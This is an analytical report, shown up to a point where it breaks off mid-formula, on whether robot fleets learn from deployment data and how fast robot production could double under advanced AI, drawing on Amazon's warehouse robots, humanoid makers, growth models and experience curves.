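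Differences between robots make shared data harder to use. Liu Dong, who runs the Chinese company XYZ Embodied AI, told Gasgoo that the company had tried training on over 200,000 raw recordings from more than 20 brands of robot, and that the result was unusable. Training became possible only after it converted the camera views and joint readings to a common format. Even robots of the same model can differ noticeably between production batches.

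This obstacle looks easier to overcome than the others. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* describes the Open X project, which combined data from 21 institutions and enabled one robot to handle an object that only other robots had encountered. Better conversion and larger models should keep reducing the problem, but neither will make a factory willing to show its production line to a competitor. A company that leases out its robots and writes data rights into every lease could avoid most of the ownership problem, which gives large fleets an advantage beyond their size.

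### What the dispute is really about

Much of the disagreement comes from different goals. Paxton wants to know what will produce a robot that can do almost anything, while Wulfmeier wants to know what will make a robot reliable enough to do one job unsupervised. A year of picking shoeboxes could be the best preparation for picking more shoeboxes and still be nearly useless for cooking.

Whether failures arrive fast enough varies from fleet to fleet. Nomagic's robots make two million picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone, according to Kahn. At 99.9% success, that would leave 2,000 failures a month, which is plenty for improving one kind of work. Paxton's description is a much better fit for a start-up with a dozen robots at each of five customers.

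They do disagree about whether skill at one job carries over to others. Wulfmeier expects Nomagic to master one task and then expand to similar ones, and he calls the company's new shoebox gripper a first direct test of how well experience transfers. Goldberg says Ambi has already moved from sorting packages to stacking them. Paxton thinks that narrowing a job enough for a robot to do it reliably removes most of what would be useful in other jobs. Fleet experiments such as *Learning While Deploying* can't settle this, because they tested robots only on jobs the robots had practised.

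*Teach and Grow* proposes a measurement that could help settle it:

D_teach = D_∞ + B × X^(−β)

D_teach is the amount of human teaching that a new task requires, X is the robot's effective reusable experience, and D_∞ is the teaching that no amount of experience can replace. B and β are positive constants. A company could estimate them by recording how many hours of teaching each new job takes as its fleet masters more jobs. If the tenth job takes far less teaching than the second, and the jobs are about equally hard, experience from narrow deployments is making the robot more general. If the tenth job takes just as much, the company will have to pay for a new round of data collection every time it enters a new line of work.

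## What warehouse and logistics fleets have learned at scale

Warehouses come closest to a real test of the data flywheel, because large robot fleets have worked in them for more than a decade. If the flywheel argument is right, those robots should have improved as they gained experience, and what they learned should have helped at new sites and with new tasks. Better skills should also have led companies to deploy more robots, which would then have collected more data.

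### A million robots and a few thousand arms

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, for about $775 million. A Kiva robot is a low, wheeled machine that drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the item a customer ordered. This saves workers a lot of walking, but they still do all the handling.

BTW Media reports that Amazon had more than 520,000 driving robots by 2022 and installed its millionth robot of any kind in June 2025. According to 虎嗅's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge of Amazon's robotics, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that the company had over a million robots, most of which move things around, and only thousands of arms that can pick things up. Even 10,000 arms would be less than 1% of the fleet. Amazon also employs more than 1.5 million people, according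 to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026).

Amazon says robots play a role in completing 75% of its orders. BTW Media points out that this includes orders where a robot brought the shelf and a person did everything else.

### What driving robots can learn

Amazon trains models on the records of its driving robots. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes models that predict how all the robots on a warehouse floor will move. The logs record each robot's position, heading and destination, and whether it is carrying a load. A robot can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The most accurate version of the model predicts each robot's next action from its recent history and its neighbours, and a simple program then updates the state of the floor. These two steps repeat until the forecast covers the next 60 seconds. Amazon hopes to use such forecasts to spot congestion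 early and send robots around it.

That version learned from about 5 million robot-hours, ten times as many as Generalist AI's GEN-1. A fleet of 500,000 robots could log as much in ten hours. But none of that data would help a robot pick up a bottle of shampoo, because the log records only that a robot is loaded, not what the load looks like or how it feels to grip.

Other warehouse fleets have the same limitation. The British company Dexory makes robots that scan racks up to 60 feet high and record the location and condition of every pallet. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Dexory sells this information to logistics companies. The information is useful for managing stock, but it contains no examples of a robot handling anything.

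The data clearly help with predicting traffic, at least. Amazon tested the models on seven days of traffic from seven floors that it had kept out of training. The best model's predicted paths were off by 8.7 metres on average, and its estimate of the time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. In further experiments, prediction error kept falling as the models and datasets grew.

Better forecasts don't automatically move goods faster. Amazon says DeepFleet cuts the robots' travel time by 10%, and Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* repeats the figure. But the DeepFleet paper tests only predictions, and BTW Media found no public before-and-after comparison to support the claim. An earlier Amazon traffic model raised throughput by 4.4% in simulation.

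If the 10% cut in travel time is right and the robots spend all their time travelling, the same fleet could make 11% more trips, which is like getting over 100,000 extra robots for free. That would be a large return on the data, but Amazon would also need fewer robots for the same work. This kind of learning enlarges a fleet only if the lower cost brings in enough new work.

### Robin and the value of recorded picks

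Amazon's best evidence that robots can learn from handling parcels comes from Robin, an arm that lifts parcels out of a pile with suction cups and places them on mobile robots. Robin can usually grip in many places but has time to check only a few. Engineers used to rank the possible grips with simple rules, such as preferring large parcels or grips near the centre.

In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023), Li, Keipour and colleagues replaced those rules with a model that estimates each grip's chance of success. Its inputs include the parcel's height, how flat its surface is and how many suction cups would touch it. The robot then uses the highest-ranked grip that it can reach without hitting anything.

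Amazon tested each method on about 1.16 million picks in its working fleet. The learned ranking succeeded 93.73% of the time, and the best-known rule, gripping near the centre, succeeded 92.28% of the time. The learned ranking therefore had 19% fewer failures, a difference that chance can't explain with samples that large. At Robin's peak of 5 million parcels a day, the learned ranking would prevent about 72,000 failed picks.

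The model needed little of the data the fleet recorded. It learned from about 395,000 picks, while the robots handled over 200 million parcels during the evaluation, or about 500 for every training pick. The researchers selected the training picks so that 15% were failures, far more than their share of normal work, because a random sample would have contained mostly successes.

This comparison shows that a learned ranking beats a hand-written rule, but not that more experience improves the ranking. Li and colleagues do report that retraining on more recent picks improved performance. Their older dataset had about 230,000 picks and their newer ones about 395,000, so the improvement could come from fresher data, more data, or both. Robin had made three billion picks by 2024. A record of its failure rate over that period would be much stronger evidence for the learning loop, but Amazon doesn't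 appear to have published one.

Working robots also have little chance to experiment. Wang, Vanbaar and colleagues explain in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* that a robot can try only one or a few picks before the pile changes, so the record never shows whether the grips it rejected would have worked. If an engineered rule chose every grip, the data cover only the grips that the rule favours. To get around this, Li's team replaced about 41,000 of the training picks with ones at random places on the parcels. Operators who want a fleet to keep learning have to use some of its working time on choices they expect to be worse.

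### Sparrow and Vulcan

Products vary more than the parcels that contain them. In 2022, Amazon introduced Sparrow, a robotic arm that moves individual products between containers. The company says Sparrow can handle more than 200 million different products, and Dresser says it now uses foundation models to do so. BTW Media notes that the 200 million figure describes the range of products, not how often Sparrow succeeds.

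Any warehouse fleet has difficulty detecting its robots' mistakes, and will record some of them as successes. In one benchmark on Amazon's public dataset of item picks, software for detecting when a robot had picked up two items at once caught only 34% of those cases at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Vulcan has a harder job because it works with fabric shelves whose small compartments are packed with unrelated products and have elastic bands across the front. One version puts items in and another takes them out. Amazon's engineers have published detailed results for both.

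*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,000 attempts by Amazon's robots to stow items in a working warehouse. The robots succeeded in 85.9% of attempts. In another 9.3%, they failed but kept hold of the item, so they could try again. The remaining 4.8% caused a problem, usually a dropped item. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour on average, while people on the same floor stowed 243. Amazon's target for the robots is 300 an hour.

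The robot chooses which item to put where, and which movement to use, partly by estimating the chance of success. In a test at one station, a model that learned those chances from experience raised the speed from about 308 items an hour to 326, a gain of 6%, which the paper rounds to 7%. To keep learning, the robot made riskier or random choices up to 5% of the time.

Hudson and colleagues say that engineers must keep collecting new training data as they change the robot's movements, because the old data describes how the robot used to move. Data therefore loses value over time, and a fleet that changes quickly may have to keep recording just to maintain its current skill.

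*Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) describes the version of the robot that takes items out. From January to March 2025, it received 6,561 requests at one warehouse. It attempted 5,157 of them and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but only 71.5% of the requests. In most of the remaining cases, it passed the request to a person because it couldn't identify the item, find a safe grip or reach an item that others were blocking.

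This robot also improved with experience, but mostly because its engineers kept finding the most common kind of failure and writing software to deal with it. For instance, letting the arm adjust its movements using live images of the item raised the success rate from 86% to 91%. Screening requests in advance, using photographs the warehouse already took of its shelves, reduced the share of requests the robot couldn't plan for from over 60% to under 20%.

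Park and colleagues expect this approach to become less efficient as the remaining failures get rarer and more varied, so they have begun to try policies trained in simulation. On a real robot, these did about as well as the hand-written movements. The team could also recreate a real failure in simulation and train the policy on it, which is close to the hypothetical drawer-opening cycle in *Physical AI*. But when the paper came out, the trained policies were still experimental, and the robots filling customers' orders used the hand-written movements.

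Vulcan has little experience compared with the driving robots. Amazon had reported 500,000 stows by spring 2025, which would take about 2,200 hours at 224 items an hour. That is less than a two-thousandth of the hours in DeepFleet's largest dataset.

### Companies that sell picking robots

Specialist picking companies depend more on learning than Amazon does, because they have no warehouses of their own to profit from. They also publish less. Nomagic's most useful figure is still Kahn's report that its VLA roughly halved interventions. Wulfmeier adds that the company can teach the model a new case with a few successful demonstrations, a simulation, or even imperfect movements by the older software. The last source is attractive because robots already at work produce it. He also says that Nomagic's vision software, after repeated improvement in customers' warehouses, outperforms the best general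 models under the same conditions, but he gives no numbers.

Covariant, a Californian start-up, trained a general model, RFM-1, partly on recordings from its robots in customers' warehouses. In August 2024, a few months after Covariant announced the model, Amazon hired three of Covariant's founders and licensed the company's technology. Amazon evidently wanted the people and the models, but the deal is weak evidence of how much the warehouse recordings had contributed to the models.

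### Packing orders with Ultra

Ultra, an American company, uses models from Physical Intelligence in robots that pack online orders at workstations designed for people. In Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra describes one robot that packed customers' orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy; remote staff handled the rest.

If that percentage refers to time, the robot needed about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. One helper could in principle look after 27 such robots, although some would need help at the same time. Ultra chose which shift to show, so an average shift may be worse.

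Two of Ultra's charts compare versions of the model. The first, with an axis from 85% to 100%, shows that the newer π0.6 succeeds more often than its predecessor, π0.5. The two models differ in many ways, so this gain can't be credited to Ultra's data. The second, with an axis from 125 to 175 items an hour, compares two versions of π0.6. The version whose initial training included Ultra's recordings packed faster. This result and a similar one from Weave's laundry robots are good evidence that recordings from paying work can improve a general model at that work. Ultra doesn't say how many hours of recordings it contributed, so outsiders can't calculate how much each hour improved the model.

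Ultra says that its remote staff's corrections go into the next version of the model and that it is moving towards hundreds of deployments. This case comes closest to a complete flywheel because the robots earn money, record the problems they encounter, and then return to work with a model trained on those problems.

### New sites and new tasks

| Fleet | Better with experience? | Help at new sites? | Help with new tasks? |
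| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's driving robots | Yes, at predicting traffic; the 10% saving in travel time is Amazon's own figure | Probably: the forecasts worked on floors kept out of training | No sign of it |
| Robin | Yes, after retraining on newer picks | Probably: one approach serves hundreds of varied workstations | The method also suits single items, with new data |
| Vulcan | Yes, mostly through engineers' fixes | No evidence: each study covers one warehouse | No evidence |
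| Nomagic | Yes, by its own account, at common trouble spots | A stated goal | Not yet shown; a first test is planned, with a shoebox gripper |
| Ultra | Yes, packing speed rose | No separate figures | No separate figures |

Robin provides some evidence that learning transfers between sites. Its training picks came from hundreds of workstations with different arms and suction tools, and the learned ranking improved results across the fleet. But nobody has reported leaving out one site, training on the others, and measuring how much new data the missing site then needed. That test would show how much a new customer gains from earlier customers' data. Wulfmeier lists what transfers best between sites among the questions Nomagic still has to answer.

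What Amazon's robots learn in one building also applies in others partly because the buildings have similar shelves, floor markers and software. A company that sells robots to many different warehouses has to learn about each customer's layout, packaging and products, and what it learns at one site may be less useful at the next.

Evidence of transfer between tasks is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested their way of predicting successful picks on both loose items and packages, which shows that engineers can reuse the method, but not that a robot that has handled a million packages needs fewer examples of loose items. Goldberg observes that Ambi Robotics moved from sorting packages to stacking them, but this is evidence of transfer only if the stacking robots needed less data because of the sorting.

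Vulcan did benefit from Amazon's existing warehouse records, though not from data on other robots' movements. It recognises products by comparing them with photographs taken across Amazon's warehouses, and it uses the stored size and weight of each item. A company with good records of its goods may have a head start in automating the handling of those goods, even if it has no robots.

### Why the fleets grew

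Most of the growth in warehouse robots had little to do with learning. Amazon passed 520,000 driving robots in 2022 and already had its millionth when it announced its DeepFleet model, so DeepFleet can't have caused that growth. Kiva's robots were worth buying from the start because they saved workers walking, so Amazon had reason to want more even if the robots never became more skilful. The hardware also improved. 虎嗅 reports that Hercules, a driving robot introduced in Amazon's European warehouses in 2017, carried heavier loads than its predecessor and had half as many parts, which made it easier to build and repair.

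Companies other than Amazon also bought warehouse automation for storage space and speed. By the end of 2025, AutoStore had sold more than 1,950 systems in which robots fetch goods from a dense grid of bins, and Symbotic, another automation company, had about $22.5 billion of orders to fill, mostly linked to Walmart.

Amazon's plans also depend on labour costs. Fortune (2025) cites estimates from internal documents, first reported by the New York Times, that robots could let the company avoid hiring 160,000 people in the US by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item. Amazon has said that documents in the same report reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy. In June 2026, Amazon presented a new driving robot as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026).

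Robots that handle objects have progressed less steadily. In October 2025, Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. Four months later, Amazon had stopped using the system, according to a note added to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), though the company said it would continue to use the underlying technology.

Even so, Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Learning could begin to drive deployment here, because an arm's value depends directly on how often it succeeds. When Vulcan gives up on an item, a driving robot has to carry the whole shelf to a person, which adds to floor traffic. The robot in Park's study would leave about 285 of every 1,000 requests for people. If better policies let it complete 90%, it would leave 100, and warehouses where it isn't yet profitable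 might start to order it.

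## How fast the number of robots could double

If better policies bring in more orders, factories will have to build more humanoids, and nobody knows exactly how many they build now. Zhang Feng, who heads a Chinese industry group, told a conference that China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). The research firm IDC counted over 19,000 from China and nearly 25,000 worldwide (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). Three other estimates for the same six months range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

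Zhang's figures leave about 1,200 robots for all other countries, while IDC's leave about 5,500, so the two sources probably define a humanoid differently. Even a single company's total depends on what is counted. Unitree, one of the largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales.

China's industry ministry expects the country's output to pass 100,000 robots in 2026, 喻 reports. That is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, though IDC's count suggests it could be too high by a factor of two, which would shift the forecast by one doubling.

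### Optimus and its hands

Tesla increased production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, about tenfold in a few months, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, which cites the same report. Managers want to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually reach 20,000 a week.

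In October, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company had installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, but that reaching full speed would take at least another year. He expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that a second line, in Texas, is designed to make ten million a year in the long term. Tesla's quarterly results don't include the number of robots it makes.

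Tesla reportedly uses most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and data collection, so for now they do little to help make more robots. The ones in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Because Tesla has no working fleet to learn from, it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At 400 robots a week, building them would take six months to a year.

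The hands are the main hardware problem. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear, and unlike human skin, they don't heal. Tesla's engineers worry about the reliability of the custom gears. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects hands to make up 20–30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run, and names motors, gears and touch sensors among the most valuable parts. Motors need strong magnets, usually made from rare-earth metals that come mostly from China. Musk told investors in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected Optimus production.

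Some suppliers can't maintain quality at higher volumes. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says the weakest part of the supply chain will determine output (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). If each part independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of being faulty or missing, only 37% of robots would have all their parts in good condition.

### Ten doublings

Going from 100,000 robots a year to 100 million takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That would take until 2036 at one doubling a year, or until 2046 at one every two years.

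The number of industrial robots, most of them arms, has grown much more slowly. According to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a press release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the number in use rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million. At that rate, the stock doubles every eight years. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots, but the stock grew by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new ones replaced old ones. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Shipments of professional service robots, such as those that carry goods, are growing faster, and rose 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to IFR (2026).

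Forecasts for humanoid shipments are closer to one doubling a year. IDC expects more than 750,000 to ship in 2030, about 15 times the annual rate of shipments it counted in the first half of 2026. That would be nearly four doublings in four years.

The early doublings are easier because a small industry can take workers, buildings and materials from larger ones. Tesla built its Optimus line where it used to make two of its car models. But making 100 million robots a year at $30,000 each would cost $3 trillion, more than the total value added by US manufacturers in 2022. An industry of that size would have to build most of its own factories and expand the industries that supply it.

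### Comparing factories with their output

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, used two methods to estimate how fast robots could multiply. Both methods assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines. The first compares the value of factories with the value they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

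A billion-dollar factory that adds a billion dollars of value a year could pay for a second factory in one year. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so by the same calculation they could pay for a doubling of their capital in just over two years. The note gives these figures in billions, but this must be a slip, because official statistics put total US output in 2022 at about $26 trillion, and manufacturing accounts for roughly a tenth of it. The slip doesn't change the ratio. The note's summary table also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formulas for both methods, although the worked examples have them in the right order.

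Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 is a simplification, because it assumes that new factories produce nothing until the whole stock has doubled. If they start producing at once and all their output goes into more factories, growth compounds and the doubling time falls to ln 2 × 5.4/2.6, or about 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital also wears out each year, the doubling time is about 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar make three adjustments to their two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they consider this a small problem because determined companies have built very ambitious ones faster. Human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of making physical capital, but they expect running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace people. They also suggest that good AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or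 less.

The whole difference between two years and one comes from the last adjustment, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The ratio also covers only manufacturing, but factories depend on mines, power stations and railways, which would have to double too. Many of today's factories make food or medicine, not machines.

### How soon a robot could pay for itself

The second method divides the cost of a robot by the value of its work in a year. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and, with AI in control, be twice as productive per hour as the average worker. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. They estimate that a humanoid costs $30,000–150,000 to make. At $100,000, the figure they use, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

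They consider this too fast for two reasons. The first is that a robot's cost today includes only a small share of the cost of its factory, which the maker might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, one year's production has to pay for the new factories, so each robot's cost includes ten times as much for the factory. The note doesn't give the factory's share of a robot's cost today. If it is a tenth, the robots can pay for their own doubling in about 10 months. If it is half, this takes about 19 months, and if it is all, about two years.

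The other reason is that a new factory now takes one or two years to build, while doubling the robots every five months would mean building factories in weeks. Together, these two problems raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years. The paper then suggests that AI could halve the cost of a robot by replacing human engineers and managers, which would bring the doubling time back to about a year or less.

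The wage figure is also a weak point, because a robot can earn as much as a scarce human worker only while robots are scarce too. Once there are tens of millions of robots, the price of manual work should fall, so each robot will take longer to pay for itself unless robots also get cheaper to make.

Outside investment could make the number of robots double faster, because investors can buy more robots than the robots' own earnings would pay for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of growth driven by advanced AI, treats self-financed growth as a "soft lower bound" and says that a doubling time measured in months is plausible. However, growth would still be limited by how quickly parts such as gears can be made.

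Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and put less weight on the payback method. In the main text, they say the first doubling might take "on the order of a year", while in the appendix they settle on a slightly different answer, "a few years, rather than months or decades". As precedents, they mention solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which at times doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw on a much larger economy while they grew, so they are better evidence for the early doublings than for the later ones. Davidson and Hadshar expect later growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper.

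### What each industry needs from the others

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes the mines and power stations that Forethought's ratio leaves out. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining aluminium smelters need. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. His calculation covers 402 industries in 2017, the most recent year with tables this detailed.

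The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the tables can describe a familiar economy growing at a normal rate, but an economy that makes mostly machines and doubles every year would be a much harder test.

To find the fastest possible growth, Binder uses a model by the mathematician John von Neumann. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes it as a choice of how much to run each production process. If s lists those amounts, B gives the inputs each process needs and A gives its outputs, the aim is to find the largest growth factor ρ for which

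A × s ≥ ρ × B × s

This has to hold for every good separately, so a surplus of steel can't make up for a shortage of motors. The economy can double in one period if ρ is 2, and it shrinks if ρ is below 1.

Suppose a robot can either build one new robot a year, using a tonne of steel, or make two tonnes of steel. If the robots didn't have to make the steel, their number could double every year. If they do, 100 robots grow at the fastest steady rate when 56 build robots and 44 make steel. A year later there are 156 robots and 88 tonnes of steel, enough for 88 of them to build robots. The proportions stay the same, and the number of robots grows 56% a year. The US tables have hundreds of goods instead of two, but the calculation works the same way.

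In today's economy, no industry can manufacture labour, so the supply of workers limits how many factories are worth building. Binder replaces workers with robots and computer chips, which the modelled economy can produce. He also leaves out consumer goods, because an economy growing as fast as possible doesn't make any. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his longer technical series, also removes what companies buy only because they employ people, such as offices, drivers' cabs and staff lunches.

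| Case | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| All output reinvested, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. This is much of the reason ordinary growth is slower than the growth in these results. Running machines for longer may also explain some of the difference. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates growth at four levels of equipment use, from current operations to the theoretical maximum.

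Robots and chips make up such a small part of the automated economy that even a tenfold increase in their cost wouldn't change the growth rate much. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double because the power stations, steelworks and machine shops behind the robot have to double too. In this model, expensive robot hands are therefore a minor problem, but hands that break after a month or can't do the work would be a serious one.

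### The effect of construction delays

Factories that open today had to start construction when the economy was smaller. If g is the growth rate with delays, r the rate without them and L the construction time in years, a simple formula for their effect is

g = r × e^(−gL)

If the doubling time would be one year without delays, r is 0.69. If every project takes a year to build, g falls to 0.44 and the doubling time rises to about 19 months. If every project takes two years, the doubling time rises to exactly two years. The formula somewhat overstates the effect of construction delays because it assumes that builders need all the materials at the start.

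The one-year case is consistent with Binder's result of well under two years. He also found that using a separate construction time for each industry, rather than one for all of them, made little difference. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he discusses why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If output doubles every year, a plain shed that opens in three months may be worth more than a building that lasts 50 years.

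### Starting from today's economy

These calculations describe an economy that already consists mostly of automated factories. Today's economy produces mainly consumer goods and services, and the machine tools for making robots are in short supply. Binder therefore used a separate 71-industry model to examine what would happen if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived now.

Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might hire more people. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production would grow much faster than the economy as a whole, from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Growing from 100,000 a year to even 20 million would take more than seven doublings.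 Robot production could grow this fast because the industry starts small and takes resources from the rest of the economy.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also has a simpler version of the transition. Each year the existing economy invests an amount I in an autonomous sector, which reinvests all its own output and grows at rate g. If the sector starts from nothing and I stays constant, its capital after t years is

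K(t) = (I / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

With a doubling time of one year, the sector's capital after five years would equal about 45 years' worth of outside investment, although outsiders would have paid in only five years' worth. Doubling annual outside investment would make the sector twice as large at every date, but that is only about a one-year head start, because the long-run growth rate stays the same.

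### Assuming that robots can already do the work

Binder and Forethought both assume that AI can already control robots well, so their doubling times of about a year include no time for robots to learn. Binder argues that AI able to do any remote job could also operate robots. These estimates therefore apply to the replication loop after robots have learned enough through the learning loop, or after something else has made that loop unnecessary. Optimus is far from that point, since it can't yet handle general tasks.

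Robots might instead learn most factory jobs but not all. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that when every task is essential, the ones machines can't do limit total output, however cheap the rest become. Binder replies that people whose work is automated can move to the remaining tasks. If humans still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks.

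Binder's arithmetic is right if the freed workers can do the remaining jobs, which may be difficult when those jobs are toolmaking or repair. By the same arithmetic, an economy with a fixed workforce can double once if robots can do half the work, 2.3 times if they can do four-fifths, and 4.3 times if they can do 95%. Ten doublings would require robots to do 99.9% of the work. Robot-making could at first double more times than this by hiring people from other industries, but the economy as a whole couldn't.

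Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of advanced AI, conclude that machines able to replicate themselves would greatly increase growth even without automated research. But this conclusion applies to fully automated production, and the last few per cent of tasks may be the hardest for robots to learn.

### Raw materials and energy

Binder doesn't expect natural resources to stop the expansion, although he thinks cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so its cost could rise a lot before it slowed growth much. If nothing else changed, mining would account for about 9% of total costs if it became ten times as expensive, and half if it became a hundred times as expensive.

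A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out that electronics need gold, and that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. The reader acknowledged that manufacturers would use less as the price rose. Materials that are hard to replace therefore pose the greatest risk to the one-year estimate, and the 2017 tables can't show which materials those will be at 20 times today's output.

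Energy also limits how fast the number of robots can double. One reader commenting on Forethought's note argued that a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself as quickly as Forethought suggests, because of the energy needed to make the copy. This is a stronger objection to Forethought's idea that robots might eventually double in days or weeks than to a first doubling that takes a year. But electricity could slow the early doublings too. In Binder's transition model, power generation takes about six years to quadruple, and by then robot factories may be competing for electricity with the data centres that run their robots.

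## Experience curves and what they predict for robots

The one-year estimates of the robot doubling time assume that robots and factories go on costing what they cost today. If they get cheaper as production grows, each doubling could take less time than the last. The case for expecting this rests on a regularity that the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936. Wright looked at what it cost one plant to build one model of aeroplane, and found that the cost fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists call the pattern Wright's law or an experience curve:

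cost of a unit = a × X^(−b)

X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first one, and b is a positive constant. People usually quote the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of X. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies the law to magnets and lasers, gives the usual conversion:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32. Cost falls to 80% of its starting level after one doubling, 64% after two and 51% after three. It halves after about 3.1 doublings, when the plant has made 8.6 times as many units as at the start. If the 100,000th robot cost $100,000, the 860,000th would cost about $50,000.

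In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on learning by doing. In his model, experience comes from making new machines, so each generation of equipment is better than the one before. Robots that build robots would fit this model unusually well.

### Forecasting with the law

A curve that fits past costs may still predict future costs badly. Researchers therefore test Wright's law by hindcasting, which means forecasting the later years of a cost record from the earlier ones and checking the result. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. A formula based on annual output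 alone, which would capture economies of scale but not experience, did worse over short periods.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with 51 products and a different statistical model. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, even though its forecasts used each product's actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

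Wright's law, which ties falling costs to cumulative production, is hard to separate from Moore's law, which ties them to time, because the output of most products grows at a fairly steady rate. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a product that gets a fifth cheaper with each doubling also gets a fifth cheaper every three years. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate changes, as it would by a very large amount in an industrial explosion.

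Experience curves can give odd results when cumulative output barely grows. For milk, the exponent that Lafond and colleagues report implies a learning rate of 83%, because milk production improved by about 2% a year while cumulative output grew by less than 1%. Most of that improvement presumably came from something other than the increase in output.

Falling costs can also increase production, since cheaper products sell better. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a simple model of this by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose manufacturers learn nothing from production, and costs and prices fall 5% a year because of progress elsewhere. Sales grow 10% a year anyway, plus about 1.5% for every 1% that the price falls, which makes roughly 19% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative production will then show a learning rate of about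 19% per doubling. If output starts doubling every year, a forecast based on that rate will have cost falling to 13% of its original level in a decade, but it will fall only to 60%.

Similarly, *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that analysts who fit a curve only to cost and output attribute savings from research spending to production.

Even someone who knows the right law needs a long record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far forecasts based on a time trend tend to miss. In the simplest version, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is

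K × √(τ + τ²/m)

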